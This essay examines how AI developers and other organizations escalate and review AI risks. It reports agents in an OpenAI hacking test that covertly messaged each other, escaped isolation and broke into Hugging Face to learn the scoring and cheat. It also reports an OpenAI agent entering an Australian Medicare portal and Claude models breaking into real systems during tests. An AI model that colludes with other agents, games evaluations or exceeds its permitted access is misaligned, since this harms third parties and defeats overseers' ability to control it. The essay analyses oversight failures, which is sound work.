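In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant each AI agent to work alone in an isolated environment. Instead, agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service that supplied software packages. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

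OpenAI had several chances to notice. The table follows the timeline that OpenAI gives in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have |
| June 27 | On-call response staff | Traced an alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the board; advised that the test need not stop |
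| July 5 to 7 | Leaders of incident response | Learned that agents had taken control of the package service; had it repaired, and testing resumed |
| July 11 to 13 | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 17 | Staff in contact with suppliers | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its newly announced break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 to 20 | Security staff, then executives | Investigated a new alert, connected it to Hugging Face and told the company |

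The team had seen the message board in May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and the on-call staff had traced it two weeks before the break-in. Yet OpenAI says the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. They repaired the service without realizing that the agents had been cooperating, and the repair happened to erase the messages. The agents built a new board on July 8.

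Even the discovery involved some luck. The July 19 alert concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, which was unrelated to how they had entered Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI might have gone on believing that it had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

These warnings seem to have been lost between teams with different jobs, not in a long chain of managers. A security engineer may see an agent scanning the network as a contained nuisance, since the test is meant to involve hacking. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, would worry more about supposedly separate agents helping each other. OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. It has the same "Whose job is this?" problem that Rakova and colleagues heard about in 2019, even with far more safety staff.

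OpenAI already used software to read its models' written reasoning and flag signs of misbehavior, but it did not run these monitors on the tests involved. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The main model in the incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a committee that reviews releases might never have considered it. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the directors' committee in its account of the weeks before the break-in, but the technical report lists both as reviewers of the repairs.

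OpenAI was fairly frank about the failure. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI said they "should" have, and acknowledged weaknesses in how it had escalated early warnings.

Its remedy centralizes the rules for responding to incidents while giving more people the authority to stop a test. A common protocol will tell staff what they have to report upward, whose job it is to deal with each report, and who has the authority to halt a test or let it resume. In June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. Under the new protocol, they must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

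The new rule should help with cases like this one, but only if the alarms are accurate enough. If most of them are false, tired staff may learn to dismiss them in 29 minutes. The share of alarms that staff dismiss, and the share of those dismissals that later prove wrong, would show whether this is happening.

### Why Australia heard in September

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The agent had been researching medical spending. Early on June 19, it entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

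Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a fairly exact account of the delay, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a retrospective search through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days later.

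The breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days, another 29 days passed before OpenAI sent the email, and the Australian government took nine days to pass the news upward. The first delay is understandable because OpenAI was not looking for such behavior at the time and found this case only when it reviewed old records. It is less clear why OpenAI then needed 29 days to send the email. The team may have been checking the finding or working through many others, but during that time the government was unaware that OpenAI's agent had entered one of its systems, even though somebody at OpenAI knew.

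OpenAI made things worse by emailing its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The wording was also easy to misread. OpenAI wrote of a "security vulnerability" and said that its model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. A hurried reader could take this for a researcher's report of a weak spot instead of an admission that an AI company's agent had already got in. A phone call to a named official would probably have reached the government faster.

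Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal its breach of an Australian health department website, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed other incidents and was introducing a new process for employees to report safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (September 16, 2026).

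### What METR could examine

Most of what outsiders know about who knew what at OpenAI comes from the company itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates their risks, and has also assessed Anthropic, did the main outside check on the Hugging Face incident. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They used AI to help read the agents' transcripts, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report.

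They confirmed that the behavior was widespread. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task.

But the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). It also excluded the training incidents from May onward. The investigators therefore could not check the most important part of the table above, how the warnings in May and June were handled.

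METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could redact nonpublic information. METR says the company removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report. It also says that it was aware of the need to keep companies willing to invite investigators, and that this affected some judgment calls during drafting. Although METR stands by its findings, an evaluator that takes no payment can still depend on a company's goodwill.

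OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but when the investigators pointed out gaps in the material, it invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. This makes conversations between staff and investigators important, because outsiders can ask for a missing dataset only after learning that it exists, and the employees who work with it are the most likely to mention it.

### The three dismissals

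On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

The three published their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI monitorable, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI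 fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information the researchers had shared.

Without that detail, outsiders cannot judge who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to control what information it releases. A description of how its agents escaped could help another developer's agents escape, and a company may be unable to discuss an employee's conduct in public. But a rule against sharing "sensitive information" could cover almost anything useful to an evaluator, and the person who decides what counts as sensitive may be the one the information embarrasses.

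The effect on other staff does not depend entirely on who is right. Suppose a researcher knows that a transcript missing from METR's set shows the agents behaving worse. If the researcher believes that three colleagues lost their jobs over how they spoke to METR, it is safest to answer only the question asked. If OpenAI clearly explained what the three did wrong, the researcher would know what to avoid. Its general statements leave employees to guess, and cautious employees will stay silent. People interviewed by Milliken and colleagues also gave fear of punishment as one reason for staying silent.

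The three researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also describes the dispute as being about how staff can work with outside evaluators.

### Short lines and dependent reviewers

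OpenAI's actions from July 20 onward are the best argument for its arrangement. The company stopped the hacking test that day, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and delayed its next model, Astra. Because one organization controls all the training runs, a few executives could stop them without negotiating with anyone. The Pentagon's central AI office, by contrast, cannot stop the Air Force's projects.

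But OpenAI acted this quickly only after senior people understood the danger, and by then the agents had already attacked another company. The pause also followed a public scandal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Executives who accept a costly delay under those conditions might still refuse one when the only pressure is a private memo from the Safety Advisory Group.

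The case against this arrangement is that internal reviewers depend on the executives whose plans they review. The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence for this. According to OpenAI, on-call staff decided to let the June test continue, and there is no sign that an executive overruled anyone. There was also no obvious commercial reason to protect the test, since the main model was not for sale. Leike's complaint about computing power, the one-week review of GPT-4o and the dismissals are stronger evidence. OpenAI has disputed the last two, but in each case the people concerned with safety lacked computing power, time or job security, which only executives could give them.

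Making the Safety Advisory Group more independent would therefore address a real weakness, but it probably would not have prevented the break-in, because the group's independence matters only once it hears of a problem. The directors' committee is already largely independent and can halt a release. It would benefit more from regular, direct reports from the people who run tests and answer alerts, including reports about models that nobody plans to release.

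It is uncertain whether those people would use such a route after October. OpenAI's new reporting process began only weeks before the dismissals, so there is little earlier data for comparison. If employees report incidents less often while monitors and outside investigators keep finding them, the three researchers will have been right about the chilling effect on reporting.

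## Anthropic: a named safety officer and outside checks on its reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also keeps development and review inside one company. It differs from OpenAI mainly in that it names an officer who must approve its decisions on severe risks and has outsiders publish reviews of its risk assessments. In November 2026 METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that Anthropic had publicly understated how much its research was speeding up.

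### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised on July 8, is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or sabotages its developer's work. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report on its public models and some that only its staff use. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it.

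If the chief executive and the safety officer must both approve a release, either can stop it, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The officer is an employee with no protected budget or term, so the chief executive can presumably prevail by appointing someone else. The policy also doesn't bar the officer from holding another job at the company. However, the officer oversees whether safety work gets enough resources, which nobody seems to have done effectively for Leike's team at OpenAI.

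After the two executives have approved the report, it normally goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. The board can presumably overrule or replace the chief executive, but the policy does not require its consent to an ordinary release.

There is one exception. Suppose Anthropic finds that a model could help someone make a weapon, but argues that a competitor's model already offers as much help. If that kind of argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This extra check is sensible because a company in a race can almost always point to a competitor.

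The trust's main power, electing directors, works slowly. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who worked for Anthropic as outside counsel, describe a group of experts that would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that directors appointed by the trust became a majority on April 14, 2026. Those directors could in principle remove a reckless chief executive, but a model can be released in an afternoon. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can halt a release.

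In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review by the time of the August report.

### Reporting a breach

Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a director must be among the recipients. Anthropic's policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who has at least as much say over releases as the officer does. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, a safeguard that Meta's planned system lacks.

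Employees also have fewer possible breaches to report since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now commits to delay mainly when it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it does not yet match.

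Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That may be right, but a tester who thinks a safeguard is too weak could once have said that Anthropic was breaking a promise, and may now only be able to disagree with two executives about how much risk is acceptable.

### What METR found

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time investigators inside Anthropic for eleven weeks ending on October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They spent roughly seven times as many working days there as the three investigators spent at OpenAI. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing, test scores and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models,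 mostly to analyse data.

METR examined how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. This matters for safety review because a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as long to examine each advance. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of this speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

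The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic understated its earlier progress or its models were less tuned to the tests than other companies' were.

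Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to maintain for someone who has also seen the internal models.

But readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help others do the same. But the explanation is also convenient for a company with trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much of the material was dangerous to publish.

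METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which they would not if METR had published only the 1.9 figure.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of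 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

A difference of 0.03 matters here because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at two, meaning double the earlier rate of AI progress. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at that rate and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

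Anthropic's August conclusion was defensible. METR's later confidence interval extends from well below two to well above it, so the evidence could support either answer. The public wording is harder to defend, because it left out doubts that Anthropic had written down. Only someone with both versions could notice the omission. That includes many insiders, since at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report. Knowing whether any of them objected would make it much easier to judge how well the internal channels work.

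Anthropic's public position began to change shortly before METR published its findings on November 5. Earlier that week, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and she judged from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10 the company amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. Under the July policy, expectations would already have been enough to reach that conclusion in August.

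Anthropic also writes the threshold it must judge itself against. It reworded the definition in April 2026 and again on July 8, a week before the date the August report covers. In July it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explained both changes publicly and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The chief executive and the officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A reviewer who tests the company against its own rules therefore also needs to track changes to them.

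### Break-ins during tests

METR's assessment concerned a gradual trend, but Anthropic also had sudden failures in 2026. Between July 30 and September 9, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In its own September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

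The disclosure dates show when the public learned of the incidents, but not when Anthropic did. A fair comparison with OpenAI's Medicare breach needs three dates for each of Anthropic's cases: the break-in, its discovery, and the first message to the system's owner. In the six weeks between the first and last disclosures, a search may have kept turning up more cases, or Anthropic may have known of several and been slow to announce them. Either way, nobody caught the faulty connections in time to prevent the break-ins.

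Anthropic's scaling policy would not have guaranteed that the right people heard quickly. It has no deadline for warning an outside organization. The board must hear promptly about a substantiated breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk, but a badly configured test may not breach the policy. The August report could also leave out anything that happened after July 15. That report did describe how Anthropic isolates models during tests, and the policy requires the company to report noteworthy departures from such descriptions. This would create a useful record, but generally in a later Risk Report, which could arrive months after the event.

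Internal review was slow in another case. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens requests for dangerous help. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, links the gap to the company's rating for chemical and biological weapons and points out that Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. A gap that long must have begun by September 2025, so Anthropic rated the risk in its February report without taking the gap into account. The company deserves some credit for disclosing an embarrassing fault that outsiders might never have found. The disclosure is also evidence that two executives can approve an assessment in good faith while an important safeguard is not working.

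### What an outside reviewer adds

Outsiders have found faults that Anthropic's staff had missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. In May, METR (2026) criticized the February report's case on automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report had adequately shown it. An internal committee that already accepts a conclusion has little reason to spend weeks checking whether the argument supports it.

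This kind of review may become more valuable as AI does more of the internal work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its main software. The August report includes Claude's review of the assessment of misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Claude can check the logic of an argument, but it can hardly review its own safety independently.

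METR is financially independent of Anthropic, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it relies on Anthropic for access, and the terms have varied a great deal. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. In the policy, Anthropic promises better terms for what it calls a full external review.

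| Review | What the reviewer can see | What Anthropic can keep out of print | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Any part of the review, or all of it | No redactions |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | The private Risk Report, internal data and staff | Any nonpublic information | Most of the key evidence redacted |
| Full external review under the policy | The Risk Report, redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require | Confidential information | Could first be compulsory for the next Risk Report |

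The review with the strictest terms had the fewest redactions, probably because a reviewer who has seen only a report has fewer secrets to reveal. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare companies' openness. Anthropic gave METR far more to work with in the acceleration assessment than OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, though Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Like embedded reviewers, they can now learn things from conversation, while METR pays their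 salaries. But they have no stop authority, and they depend on Anthropic's goodwill because it can end the arrangement.

The November announcement about the threshold makes outside review harder for Anthropic to avoid. Once the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must send any Risk Report covering that model to an outside reviewer if the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic had no such duty while it maintained that the figure METR disputed was below two, so that figure also determined whether outside review was required.

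The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. Under the current procedure, the outside reviewers will receive it within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer will already have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to schedule the outside review before the board's and the trust's, which would at least let the directors and trustees read the criticism before they respond.

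## AI governance boards in companies and government agencies

Anthropic and OpenAI can retrain a model that fails a test. Most organizations buy their AI or build small systems on top of someone else's model, so when they find a fault in a system, they can only restrict its use, ask the supplier to fix it, or do without it. Many leave this decision to an AI governance board.

### How a case moves through a board

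Suppose a hospital group wants to buy software that listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. The manager requesting it fills in an intake form about what the software does, whose data it uses and whom it could harm. Staff then assess the risk. A tool for booking meeting rooms could go ahead under standard conditions, but the note-writing software handles medical records, so it goes to the board. The board might ask how often the software invents a symptom, then approve it on condition that a doctor checks every note.

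A board also needs rules for exceptions and appeals. In an emergency, for example, the hospital may want permission to start before the review. Exceptions should have an end date, or they easily become routine. A manager whose project the board refuses may want to appeal to the chief executive. Appeals can correct the board's mistakes, but they also give unsafe projects a second chance at approval, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. The board could offset some of this risk by also letting members appeal approvals they voted against.

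Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2021), a guide for organizations that want such a board, covers other matters to settle in advance, including who must consult the board, what authority it has, how long its reviews may take and how the organization will audit it.

### IBM's board

IBM set up its AI Ethics Board in 2019 and has described it in some detail, though IBM is not a typical case because it sells AI as well as using it. *Responsible Use of Technology* (Ganapini, 2021) summarizes the plan as a board that would "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the company's AI.

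IBM's AI board was turning down business within about a year of being set up. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its facial recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. The board, made up of about 20 department leaders, declined. According to *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story published by Euronews, the board concluded that manual checks would be enough and less intrusive, because they would not involve keeping photos for an AI database. The story also reports that a Google Cloud committee refused to help a financial company judge people's creditworthiness, even though Google thought this market could be worth billions of dollars a year.

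Most cases at IBM start below the board, with an "AI Ethics Focal Point" in each business unit. The focal point assesses the data, the users and any harmful secondary uses of a proposed use, sets safeguards and forwards the harder cases to the board. Above the board, a Policy Advisory Committee of senior executives helps decide how much risk the company will accept. A project office helps set the board's agenda, according to IBM's account of the four roles.

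This is a sensible way to use 20 busy executives, but the board then depends on the focal points, who are embedded reviewers. If a focal point underrates a case, the board may never see it. Board members also differ in what they stand to gain from a sale. Members quoted in IBM's five-year review (2024) include the chief sustainability officer and the general manager who runs product management for IBM's data and AI software.

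The five-year review omits the number of cases the board has considered, changed or refused. IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* does say that the company has approved more than 2,000 data sets and models for possible reuse. Approving components in advance can save a lot of repeated work, but the number of approvals does not show how strict the reviews were.

In June 2020, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company would stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition. Three years later, IBM signed a $69.8 million contract with the British government for a platform that would eventually match faces for immigration officials and police, as The Verge reported in a story excerpted in beSpacific's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition then signed a $69.8M contract*. The platform compares one face with a whole database. In September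 2020, IBM had called this the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance, according to Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. An IBM spokesman said the contract did not conflict with the company's promise because the platform was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance.

IBM's five-year review does not mention the contract, although it came out more than a year later. If the board approved the contract, its reasons would be the best available evidence of how it weighs a valuable sale against its earlier objections. If nobody asked the board, IBM bypassed it on a technology the company had once refused to supply.

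IBM's board is now called the Responsible Technology Board and also covers quantum computing. Its co-chairs compare governance to a car's brakes, which "give us the ability to drive faster", and IBM lists speed among the goals the board should help teams achieve. That gives the board the same conflict of goals as the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division.

### A luxury group with more than 50 businesses

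IBM's board can at least refuse a project. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues studied a company whose headquarters had principles but little means of enforcing them. They do not name the company, but five of the nine authors work for LVMH, the French luxury group, and the other four are at Stanford University.

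The group has more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other industries, and each has its own data and developers and can decide what AI to use. Headquarters had issued a charter for all units on fairness, privacy and similar principles, but was still working out how to check whether they followed it.

The study ran from June 2024 to May 2025. The company chose which algorithms to examine, giving priority to common or high-risk ones, such as those that recommend products or forecast sales. The researchers read internal documents and interviewed staff at headquarters and in selected units, including lawyers, data scientists and product owners. Halfway through, they began asking for written answers first, then using interviews to clarify them. They do not report how many people they interviewed. They did not inspect code or test any model, and they left out AI that the company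 had bought from suppliers.

They found four recurring problems:

- Units interpreted the charter in their own ways, and its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts.
- Teams had tools for measuring fairness and explaining models, but often did not know which measure suited their system. Some measured only performance.
- Practices such as asking for consent, or testing a model on different groups of customers, varied by region and by department.
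- High-risk projects often had no single escalation path, and units could deal with an incident themselves without telling the rest of the group.

LVMH employees helped write this paper, so its unflattering findings are fairly believable. But LVMH chose the cases, so there may be worse problems elsewhere.

The missing escalation path matters most for safety, because headquarters had helped develop more than half of the AI systems in use across the units. When a group centralizes development but not review, a fault can reach every unit even if only one unit knows about it. For example, one brand might discover that a shared recommendation model predicted a customer's pregnancy from her purchases and emailed her about baby clothes before she had told her family. That brand might fix its own version while the other brands keep sending such emails.

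The proposed remedy is a federated framework with three layers, called Adaptive Responsible AI Governance (ARGO). Headquarters sets minimum standards, including a checklist for identifying high-risk uses and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. A central team supplies tools, training and a simple reporting system. The units review and monitor their own systems and report incidents. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues advise companies to "prioritize visibility over control", so that headquarters knows where the group uses AI and who has evaluated it, without prescribing every step.

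ARGO would probably help with the pregnancy example, because the brand would have to report the incident. But units would still review their own systems, and the central team would have no stated power to stop a system. That may be acceptable for systems that recommend handbags, but it is harder to defend for those that screen job applicants. The researchers argue that ARGO avoids the bottlenecks of a central board. However, they studied one decentralized company, so they had no central board for comparison, and they report no results from a company that has adopted the framework.

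### What practitioners and experts prefer

Unclear responsibility is an old complaint. In the 2019 interviews by Rakova and colleagues, the most common problems were a lack of accountability, badly aligned incentives and companies that acted only under outside pressure. Interviewees hoped their employers would come to anticipate harm and build responsible practices into every part of the organization. Five years later, the luxury group had a charter, tools and the beginnings of a responsible AI office, but its staff still had trouble working out who should handle a risk. The two studies are too different to show a trend, but the second shows that a company can set up most of the usual governance structures without settling who is responsible for handling risks.

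Experts tend to recommend a mix of central and local control. For MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, 12 panelists considered whether one function should manage responsible AI. Half agreed, but 11 of the 12 described an arrangement that combined centralized and decentralized elements, so the title suggests more support for centralizing than the panelists gave. David Hardoon, an executive at a Philippine bank, strongly agreed with centralizing but wanted each function to carry out the rules itself.

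Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed. She argued that sending every project through the same controls works badly for complex projects, and that central management excludes people in the development chain whose expertise the review needs. Paula Goldman of Salesforce took neither side. She thought engineering, security and legal staff should each handle their own part, with an oversight function covering the whole.

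The article also warns that a central team becomes a bottleneck if it covers every use of AI, but misses risks elsewhere if it covers only recognized AI projects. This seems right, and it applies equally to boards. Still, the panel's 12 invited experts are not a representative sample, and the magazine ran the panel with Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on the subject.

Surveys cannot easily show how common each arrangement is because the categories overlap. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), a survey of companies, listed a cross-functional committee, an AI ethics board, a dedicated senior executive and responsibility spread across business units as possible answers. IBM would fit at least three of them. Similarly, a count of companies whose directors oversee AI could group boards that hear one briefing a year with boards that can halt a release.

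There is better survey evidence that central offices lose track of AI. IBM (2026), working with Oxford Economics, surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies. Seventy percent said teams in their organizations deployed technology faster than the IT department could track, and two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM sells software for tracking AI, and executives may exaggerate a problem that justifies a bigger budget, but the answers fit what auditors found at the IRS.

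### Boards in US federal agencies

In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish plans for governing AI. It also required the largest agencies to have AI governance boards.

Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined public records as of October 2024. It found that 86 percent of 35 large departments and agencies, including the 24 biggest, had submitted a required plan or written statement about their use of AI. Only 12 percent of the agencies covered by an earlier order had published the plans it required.

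The plans contained less detail about what the boards would do. Of 42 agencies that filed plans, 37 mentioned an internal AI governance body. Fourteen specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and only nine explained how these would work.

The researchers also identified 80 chief AI officers, 89 percent of whom already had another main job, such as chief information officer. Such an official knows the agency's systems and has the standing to change them, but may also be the person who bought them. About 65 percent of agencies had not specifically requested AI funds in their fiscal 2025 budgets. Excluding the Pentagon, the agencies that had requested funds asked for an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office, enough for only one or two people.

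Public documents can show that a board exists, but not whether it has ever changed a project. Audits like the one of the FBI's AI Ethics Council come closer to showing whether it has.

In April 2025 OMB issued a new memo directing agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) reports that agencies listed 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". If the 24 largest agencies split these uses equally, each would have about 150. A board that met monthly and reviewed every use once a year would have to review 12 or 13 per meeting, or one or two if it reviewed only high-impact uses. Limiting review to high-impact uses therefore makes the work manageable, provided that uses are labeled correctly.

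Agencies are also poor at learning from each other's purchases. OMB wants them to share what they know through an online repository run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. None of the four systematically recorded lessons, because their policies did not require it.

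For example, Veterans Affairs dropped a suicide prevention tool in January 2023 after deciding it was not enough of an improvement to justify its cost. Officials did not record any lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases for the same purpose. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), staff noticed that a model for assessing storm damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the supplier but did not document the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract after a disaster elsewhere. The agency has since retired the system.

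In a second FEMA purchase, officials trying to meet a deadline bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract, then found they could not require the supplier to test it after the award. A board that reviewed such a tool a month later could ask for more testing, but the supplier could refuse. Boards that want enforceable conditions need to review a purchase before anyone signs the contract.

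The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, and GAO did not trace any harm to a missing lesson. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

### Auditing the reviewers

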